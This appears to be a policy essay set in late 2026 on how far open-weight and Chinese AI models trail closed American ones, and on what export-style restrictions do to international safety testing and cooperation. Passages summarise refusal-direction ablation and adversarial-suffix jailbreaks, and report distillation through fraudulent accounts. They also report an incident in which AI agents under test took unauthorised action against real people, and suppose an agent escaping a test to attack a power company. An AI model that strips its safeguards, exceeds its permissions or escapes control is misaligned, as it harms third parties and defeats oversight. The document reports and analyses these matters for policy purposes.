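Few people outside the developer can test an unreleased model, so the best evidence is how long open-weight models have taken to catch up with closed ones. In 2026 this is nearly the same as how far Chinese models trail American ones, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. Recent estimates range from about two to eight months, and much of that spread comes from differences in how people measured the gap.

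### Measuring the gap in months

The usual way to measure the lag is to count the days between an open-weight model's release and the first day a closed model did as well on the same test. Raschka (2026) used this method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, with an index built for comparisons over time by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score.

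By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. It grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it drops. Raschka's figures for earlier releases don't show a steady trend either: Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026.

The same data allow a rough estimate for the June order. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched on 9 June. Foreigners could therefore download a model at Fable 5's level by 4 November, 148 days after the launch. If Washington had kept the order in force, people who needed their own copy of such a model would have waited up to five months.

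Most customers would have waited less, because they only needed a hosted model and the order covered only Anthropic's. OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 in early July, according to The News International. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* because experts disagreed about which was the best closed model. A bank in Paris might have lost about a month. The US government would have had to restrict every American developer with a comparable model to make the lag longer.

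#### Epoch AI's four months

The research group Epoch AI averaged the gap between open-weight and closed models over a period, so the result doesn't depend on a single day. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

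Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up favours open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher would raise the estimated lag from four months to six. Mozilla also estimates a four-month lag for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

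#### CAISI's eight months

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of many models on many tasks, then compares the abilities of American and Chinese models over time. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving it by ten.

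In May 2026 CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. This gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the tasks at a certain level of difficulty, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results put the model only about two months behind. This differs from CAISI's estimate mainly because the two used different tests. On a public set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent. On a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its estimate more trustworthy than DeepSeek's.

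#### Private tests and unreleased models

Artificial Analysis found a similar effect in October, when it revised its main index so that 60 per cent of the score came from tests with private questions or answers. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one. The revision also added harder tests, so the private questions and answers may not explain the whole change. But Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Estimates of the gap that rely on public tests are therefore probably too low.

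The 12-point gap was for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet published. The best model that people could already download was 26 points behind. Moonshot published the weights eight days later, so the 26-point figure was badly out of date in November.

Closed laboratories also leave some of their strongest models unreleased, as both Raschka and Epoch AI point out. Customers lose nothing when a model that was never for sale stays unavailable. But if a government restricts a model before its release, the lag should be measured from when the laboratory has the model, which could make it longer than any of these estimates.

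Another weakness of these methods is that they all measure only how long catching up took in the past. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while Fable 5 was already 9 points ahead of GLM-5.2. Nobody could tell from the 3.4-month lag how long closing that 9-point gap would take.

#### Forecasts of the gap closing

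Forecasters have still tried to predict how the gap will change. In June, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through the shrinking gap on one index in *Prediction* and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin had warned that one index might mislead, and found that the average lag across 18 tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. In July, some analysts expected Kimi K3 to narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks", according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026).

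Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era a closed laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out how it did so. The researchers found that open models matched the closed model that started each new era in half the time it took in the era before. The average lag can still stay flat, because the closed laboratories keep improving their models after the first one. Three eras give only two halvings, so I would not rely on the pattern continuing.

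### Cyber skills and other abilities

A general index can hide the lag in the ability that worries a government most. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest record on cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, uses two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it did about as well as one released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models released during most of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

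AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. A model may also get stuck halfway through an attack because it can't plan a long task, rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

Testers disagree about whether open models are further behind in hacking than in other work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model to one from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cyber skills, so it was less far behind in hacking. By contrast, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cyber skills, compared with Epoch AI's overall estimate of four months. They warn that some of the cyber scores rest on only a few tests. The CAISI and Epoch AI estimates are also for different models and months.

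| Who measured, in 2026 | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | The best one on each day | Overall | 4, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
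| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

#### What a weaker model can still do

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July. In one test, they gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and asked them to build attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that the best American models achieved the most serious result, running any code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

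Kimi K3 did better at attacking a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. However, the simulation had no defenders, who might notice the failed attempts on a real network.

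The institutes call these results preliminary. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to find out what the models could do. Foreign customers could not buy those versions, so the gap between Kimi K3 and the hacking help they could buy was probably smaller than the measured gap.

Some attacks don't need the latest model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes an experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Keeping a stronger model from foreigners would do little to prevent such attacks.

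#### Research, office work and programming

The gap has almost disappeared in school mathematics. It is wide in computational scientific research, where Artificial Analysis scored the best closed model at 63 per cent, Kimi K3.1 Pro at 34 per cent and the best model with published weights at 13 per cent. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other model on Artificial Analysis's test of command-line work. Epoch AI put the gap at about seven months for judging furniture assembly from photographs.

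Open-weight models may be worse at ordinary office work than you would expect from their test scores. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. No model was reliably good enough. The closed models did well on clearly defined tasks, but the open-weight ones struggled even with those. A foreign research company could therefore lose more from a restriction than a foreign programmer would.

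### How distillation and theft shorten the delay

A developer that distils a rival's model still needs a good model of its own to start from and chips to train it, but training on the rival's answers can save months of experiments. Cloutier and colleagues name distillation as one reason no laboratory's advances stay secret for long. They don't separate its effect from that of published research or independent discovery.

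American developers have repeatedly reported foreign companies training on their models' outputs. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said there was substantial evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

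These are accusations by competitors, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the Chinese models improved. But the accusations do show how weak a ban on users can be. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, so by its own account the three companies got round a restriction that already existed. A national order would have legally required Anthropic to keep them out but given it no better way to recognise them.

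Measures against distillation can also drive away honest customers. In March 2026 Anthropic added code to its programming tool, Claude Code, to check whether a user was in China or had links to a Chinese laboratory. The News International reports that Alibaba banned the tool for its staff after a developer found the code. Anthropic said it would remove the code.

Holding a model back entirely prevents others from distilling it, since they have no answers to collect. Limiting it to vetted partners should help too. But about five months after Claude Mythos Preview, Z.ai published a model that came close to it in Anthropic's own tests of complete exploits, even though Mythos Preview was never on general sale. Z.ai may have learned from similar models that were on sale, or it may have just done good research. Either way, keeping one model private did not extend the lead much beyond the usual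 lag.

Stealing a model's weights ends the delay for the thief. Everyone else still has to wait unless the thief publishes them, and an intelligence service has good reason not to. A restriction can therefore hold back ordinary foreign companies for six months even if a foreign army steals the model in the first week.

### Whether the delay is worth its price

A simple test brings these numbers together. Let:

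- d be the share of the intended targets that the restriction keeps out
- h be the harm avoided each month if it kept all of them out
- c be the monthly cost, such as lost sales and foreign hospitals left without a useful tool
- L be the substitution lag in months
- F be the lasting loss from customers who leave for good.

The restriction pays only if:

(d × h − c) × L > F

Suppose d is 0.6, h is 100, c is 30 and F is 120, in whatever units the government uses for harm and money. Each month the restriction avoids 60 units of harm and costs 30, a net gain of 30. It needs more than four months to outweigh the 120 lost from customers who leave permanently.

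These values are invented, but four months is in the middle of the real estimates. With Raschka's estimate of 93 days, or about 3.1 months, the restriction would lose 27 units, while with CAISI's eight months it would gain 120. Two officials who agreed about every danger and drawback could still reach opposite conclusions because they trusted different tests.

The share of targets kept out matters at least as much:

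| d | Net gain per month | Lag needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30 | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6 months |
| 0.4 | 10 | 12 months |
| 0.3 | 0 | No lag is long enough |

If half the targets can get in through borrowed accounts or front companies, the restriction works only if the lag is near the top of the measured range. If 60 per cent can get in, the lag must be longer than any yet measured. Improving the checks on users would often make a restriction more effective than widening the ban would.

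L also can't be longer than the restriction itself. The controls of June 2026 lasted 18 days, or about 0.6 months. At 30 units a month, the gain would be at most 18 units, far below the invented loss of 120. The real order's benefits might still have exceeded its losses if few customers left, or if the safeguards that Anthropic added were valuable enough, though the test doesn't count a developer's concessions as a benefit.

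A restriction may keep preventing harm after foreigners catch up. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. If a software company uses those months to find and fix the worst flaws in its software, attackers who get an equal model later will find less to exploit. This is probably the best argument for a short delay, but it works only if defenders have access in the meantime, and a ban on all foreigners shuts out foreign defenders.

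The test also treats everyone the restriction targets alike. A restriction that stops 95 per cent of would-be attackers may prevent very little of the harm if the other 5 per cent are intelligence services. Officials would do better to weight each group by the damage it could do, and they should count only the risk that the model adds.

F is hard to estimate because it depends on L and on the government's reputation. Some customers leave only after months without a model, while others leave after a single day because they no longer trust the supplier. A second cut-off would convince more customers to leave. A restriction may also persuade foreign laboratories to work faster, which would shorten the lag the next time. An average value for h handles rare disasters badly. If there is a small chance that a model would help someone start an epidemic, officials might accept a large certain loss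 for even two months of delay.

### What foreign customers and governments did

F is also the value that the events of 2026 should help most in estimating, since many customers lost Fable 5 overnight. Use of open-weight models grew around that time. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

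The two figures don't show that the order caused that growth, because they are months apart and the open models had also become much better. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, whereas hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work in 2025. Price is another reason to switch. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 to run with GLM-5.2 and $85 with comparable closed models. The News International reports that some American companies chose Chinese models to save money, and those companies had no reason to fear a rule against foreigners.

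American and foreign customers lost Fable 5 for the same 18 days, but only foreign customers had reason to worry that the next order would single them out. If they moved away from American models faster than American customers did after 1 July, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the lasting loss. Anthropic and the cloud companies have the sales records to calculate it.

Government spending on national models is easier to find but is even weaker evidence of the order's effect, because the largest programmes predate it. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres in February 2025. India chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model that April, and South Korea picked five teams to develop its own models in August. Ministers in all these places already wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers. They will very likely cite the June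 order as an example in budget debates, but that is a prediction about future spending.

New national models would also take years to affect the substitution lag. A government that wants an alternative to American models this month will probably download a Chinese one, and China's draft rules would still allow that.

What has been said about the Chinese plans so far is mostly prediction. Experts cited by The News International say that foreign access is key to China's AI expansion and that only security concerns could justify blocking it. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expects Beijing to accept that some models will eventually become dangerous.

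If the Chinese government stopped new open releases, foreigners who want to run a model themselves would turn to the best American open model. In December that was Amazon's Ergo. It scored as well as a closed model from June, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched one from September, so these users would at first lose about three months of progress. How long they stayed behind would depend on how often Amazon and other American developers released better open models. Those willing to use a hosted American model would lose no capability, but they would probably pay more and would again depend on the US government's permission.

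## What outward restrictions do to international safety cooperation

Foreign safety testers also depend on the US government's goodwill. Britain's AISI often tests leading models before their release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

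Much international work on AI safety is practical. Institutes test foreign models, researchers study published weights, and companies warn each other about incidents and software flaws. Governments also try to negotiate limits. A restriction on foreign access can disrupt all of this, even if the government imposing it only meant to stop spies and hackers.

### Testing American models from abroad

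The June order made no exception for allies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that American limits on access affect foreign safety institutes, among others. Britain asked for an exemption and the US government refused, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

It is less clear what AISI lost in practice. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release and that both were now unavailable worldwide, but did not say whether AISI could still use them (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 (Defense One, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026), so it would be surprising if British testers had kept it.

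The timing limited the damage because AISI had already done its pre-release tests. However, Anthropic spent the following weeks building the classifier that ended the dispute. CAISI, the American testing centre, examined the new safeguards, but it would have been useful to have a second institute try to break them.

Access to a model doesn't give testers any power over its release. In the same debate, a peer said AISI had found ways round both models' safeguards, including flaws that might reveal instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this.

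By late July AISI was testing Mythos 5 again. AISI's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. Testers need these conditions to find out what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

#### The White House request of September

AISI next lost access on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. No export order was involved, and comparable American organisations had the model. The Financial Times called this the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a British government spokesperson said that OpenAI did let AISI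 test GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The official reason, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

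American officials have a decent reason to delay sharing a model briefly if it can find flaws in government networks, because they will want to fix those flaws before anyone abroad can look. But a long delay could keep AISI from testing the model before release. Chatham House reports that an executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before general release. If American agencies used all 30 days, AISI would get the model no earlier than the public, whereas sharing it after 15 days would let both countries test it before launch.

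Washington reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was probably longer, since Mythos 5.1 had launched more than three weeks before Politico's report.

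American developers are again allowed to give AISI early access, but they don't have to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain would need new legislation to compel them. With such a law, Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but Washington could still forbid the test. In that case, the developer might delay its British launch.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more models to be withheld, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a worrying precedent and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If Brundage is right, excluding AISI also deprives Americans of some of the best checks on the models they use. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says that as models become more sophisticated, outside testers will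 need more access to help developers find jailbreaks and other security problems.

Institutes can still share methods when they can't share models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that an international network of institutes met in Seoul and published its best practice. Several national institutes also use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. But if only one institute has the model, the others can't check its results. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates at a Seoul meeting in July wanted Washington to share relevant information earlier next time.

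### Safety research that needs open weights

Some safety research needs more than a model's answers.

| Research | What the researcher needs | Is a hosted model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous abilities | Answers with the safeguards off | Yes, if the developer switches them off |
| Finding jailbreaks | Many answers; the weights make some searches much faster | Often |
| Explaining a behaviour from the inside | The model's internal activity and a way to change it | Only with special tools from the developer |
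| Testing whether safeguards survive further training | The weights or a fine-tuning service | Partly |
| Repeating an old experiment | An unchanged copy of the model | Only while the developer keeps that version running |

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of research that needs access to a model's internals, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models harmful and harmless requests and compared each model's average internal activity for the two kinds. The difference gave them one direction in each model's internal space. Removing that direction from a model's activity largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones.

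The experiment also gave anyone with the weights an easy way to remove safeguards, so it supports both sides of the argument about open release. But developers of closed models also need to know how shallow such safeguards can be. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used open weights to compute strings of characters that broke a model's safeguards, and many also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT.

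If governments withheld the best weights, researchers would still have the older ones, and they could study basic behaviour such as refusal in small models. They would have more trouble studying behaviour that appears mainly in the strongest models, such as cheating on tasks that take many hours.

The June order took no weights away from researchers, because Anthropic had never published any. If China stopped open releases, the harm would be far greater, because researchers would have to rely on weaker American models. AISI would also lose the ability to download new Chinese models and test them without anyone's permission, as it did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In this respect, Chinese models are currently easier for it to test than American ones.

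China's draft would still allow most of this research. 谢 and 黄 report that the automatic licence would cover open releases, exports for joint research that uses foreign resources, and exports for work on international standards. A Chinese laboratory could then share a restricted technique with a university in Singapore fairly quickly, though travel curbs might keep its engineers from going there to explain it.

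A developer that keeps its weights closed can still let approved foreign researchers study the model's internals on its own servers. This access would be enough for many experiments, but the developer would choose who gets it and could end it after an embarrassing result.

### Incident reports and early access for defenders

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine cyber test. The team found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published a technical report so that other testers could learn from the failure. This disclosure is a good argument for letting foreigners test American models, but it also gives the US government a reason to ask how safely they do it.

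President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The reports go to US officials, so how much the rule helps other countries depends on what those officials share.

The June order may also have discouraged people from reporting problems. After Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned the government about the Fable 5 bypass, every customer lost the model within days, including Amazon's own. A foreign company that finds a similar flaw may now tell only the developer, or nobody, if it fears that the government will respond by cutting off its access.

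Defenders abroad have generally had to wait longer than testers for models that find software flaws. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the order blocked that access days later. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September and did not yet have Mythos 5.1.

AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills. If attackers could download a similar model after that long, ENISA lost between about 40 and 75 per cent of its head start to that delay of about three months.

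The US government must now also approve the lists of partners that get this head start through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree.

Denying foreign defenders access to American models can hurt Americans, because both groups use much of the same software. If a French bank finds a flaw in a common web server and the server's maintainers fix it, American banks benefit too. Foreign users also need to install American fixes quickly, because an open-weight model can turn a published fix into an attack, as the Firefox experiment showed.

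Defenders without the newest model can still do some things to protect themselves. The British minister told the Lords that basic precautions generally make attacks with such models less effective, and a paper publicised by the University of Surrey recommends that mid-sized countries keep spending on security basics.

### Whether restrictions make an agreement easier

An agreement to hold back dangerous models works only if everyone able to release one joins it. Ten governments form 45 pairs that need to trust each other, compared with one pair for two governments. Nobody can negotiate with everyone who downloads a public model. Limiting weights to a few holders could therefore make an agreement much easier to reach and to check.

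In the June order and the October draft, Washington and Beijing also accepted that some AI is too dangerous to spread freely. 谢 and 黄 report that China's commerce ministry called for talks with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. If the two governments agreed on a test for dangerous models, China could use its new licensing system to hold back any that failed.

But neither government has yet done much to reduce the number of holders. The June order left every rival developer in business, and China's draft would let open releases continue. Supporters of an agreement would need tighter control of unpublished weights than either country has adopted.

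Critics argue that restrictions damage the trust an agreement would require. The White House kept its framework for reviewing models private, which left allies guessing how it would work, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Some secrecy makes sense, because a published list of tests would help developers prepare for them. But governments can hardly agree on what counts as dangerous if one of them won't describe its standard.

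Sudden restrictions also make allies feel that they are treated like any other foreign country. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply with the June order, according to *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026). Kim Myuhng-joo, head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, told Yoo of growing concerns that tighter American and Chinese controls could put countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

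Some of those countries may respond by building their own models. According to Key, *Europe 2031*, a June report by European researchers and investors, recommends a coalition of middle powers including Britain. Members of the Lords also pressed for a British model. If restrictions help such plans win funding, there will eventually be more developers to include in any agreement. Restrictions help cooperation only if they slow the spread of advanced models more than they encourage new developers.

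Chatham House separately objects that holding a model back just before release doesn't slow the research behind it, and that excluding allies leaves everyone with less shared evidence for handling a crisis such as an AI-enabled financial crash. This seems right about the June order, though a restriction that kept a dangerous model from attackers could make such a crisis less likely.

### What race models predict

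Economists and philosophers have used simple mathematical models to study how competition affects safety. The best known is from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In it, n teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down:

score = c − s

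The team with the highest score always wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of 0. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The teams' best choices depend on what they know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ ÷ (n × e).
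- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c ÷ (1 + e × (n − 1)).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ ÷ e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case, s cannot exceed 1. The last formula gives the highest s at which the second team gains nothing by cheating. To overtake the leader, that team has to lower its safety to just under s − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. It holds back only if s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e) × s, which means s can be at most Δ ÷ e.

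For two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Capability matters little (μ = 0.5) | Capability matters more (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 78% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 23% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more information raises the risk, which is true if laboratories start from complete ignorance. But a real laboratory knows roughly how good its own model is, so the useful comparison is between the last two rows. There, secrecy about rivals makes the race more dangerous in the first column and slightly safer in the second.

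The model also supports the argument for fewer holders, except when enmity is very low. Under complete ignorance, safety depends on the number of teams multiplied by the level of enmity. Cutting the number of teams from four to three makes the race safer, but raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.67 cancels the gain. Outward restrictions could easily raise enmity, because a country that expects to lose access to the winner's AI has less to gain from a rival's safe victory.

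*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a later model that keeps the trade-off between safety and speed but lets chance help decide the winner. It calls a race decisive if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, and finds that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Teams that learn about their rivals compete less if they are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead if they are close. The second effect outweighs the first when the race is decisive enough.

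For restrictions, this means that hiding American progress from Chinese laboratories could reduce risk if the two countries' laboratories are close and a small lead matters a great deal. If the American laboratories are well ahead, revealing their progress might make the race less intense. Estimates of the gap differ, and nobody knows how decisive a lead would be, so models of the race can't show whether hiding progress would reduce risk.

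Both models also leave out much of what cooperation involves. In them, teams can't sign an agreement or teach each other a safety technique, and the only danger comes from the winner's AI, which excludes misuse of older AI systems. Their results about information concern rivals' capabilities, so they aren't a reason to hide an incident report or a better way of testing safeguards.

### Nuclear non-proliferation and China's export offer

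The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the best-known bargain that exchanges restraint for access. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and other members promise to help them through trade and scientific exchange. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

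China's commerce ministry has made an offer that resembles the access half of this bargain. It promises to ease technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when they need them to build AI capacity, share technology or develop rules together. If Malaysia were a member, for example, a public hospital there might get a licensed copy of a restricted Chinese medical model sooner than a hospital in a non-member country.

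The ministry did not mention anything members would have to promise in return. As it stands, the offer rewards them for joining a Chinese-backed organisation rather than for showing restraint. China could bring the offer closer to the nuclear bargain by requiring members to protect the weights, not share them and report misuse. China would then also need to accept some limit on its own models, or members might see the arrangement as a way for it to keep its lead.

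Checking such promises would be harder than checking nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium to find out whether any is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. Even physical goods can be misused. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and exporting countries responded by coordinating their controls.

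Hosted access fits a bargain of this kind better than copies of the model do, because the supplier can end access if a member breaks its promise. But the supplier can also end it for any other reason, as foreign customers learned in June. A fair bargain would need rules on when the supplier may end access.

### Talks between governments in late 2026

The National (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to start discussions on AI after President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States. PBS News described progress in October on the two countries notifying each other of dangerous incidents. This is a sensible place to start because neither side has to reveal a model or stop building one. A promise to hold back dangerous models would be much harder to negotiate, and the two governments had not reported one as of October.

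Among allies, the discussion is more about access. Chatham House reports attempts at the June G7 summit to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for advanced AI. Such a scheme would help Britain and Japan but might convince other countries that they need to use Chinese models or build their own.

Britain wants a broader agreement. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Britain was preparing to call for international regulation. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include both the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

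The compact is still a proposal. Its first principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, should be easy for Beijing to support, since China's commerce ministry used almost the same words to defend its draft. Independent checks will be harder to agree on, because the checkers need access to the models. Britain could use the negotiations to get a firmer promise of early access for AISI than the one it lost in September. But the Trump administration has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements for developers, although The Straits Times says that may be changing.

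### A restriction that leaves room for cooperation

Governments could avoid much of this damage by writing exceptions into a restriction from the start. The US government showed in June that it could do so, when its second letter exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees. An equivalent letter that tried to protect safety work could:

- let named foreign institutes keep testing the model on the developer's servers, with safeguards off where necessary
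- tell other governments about the restriction before it takes effect, over a confidential channel
- describe the danger and what the developer must do to end the restriction
- give national cybersecurity agencies continued access for defensive work
- leave people free to report incidents and share safety techniques across borders.

The exemption for testers would be the easiest to enforce, because it covers a few known people and no weights leave the country. The Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would be harder to withdraw quietly than a company's voluntary offer, although a government could still break it in an emergency.

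Every exception adds some risk. A foreign institute is an attractive target for spies, and AISI's July incident shows that careful testers can lose control of an experiment. Washington could reasonably ask for minimum security standards and the right to suspend an institute that fails to meet them. Early notice of a restriction could leak, and foreign laboratories might then rush to collect the model's answers for distillation. A few hours' warning would leave less time for that but would also give hospitals and banks less time to switch to another model.

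China and the United States are unlikely to give each other's testers early access to their strongest models. They could still agree to explain new restrictions to each other and to report incidents that might spread abroad. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and attacked a Chinese power company, for example, Chinese officials would need to know quickly that the attack was an accident.
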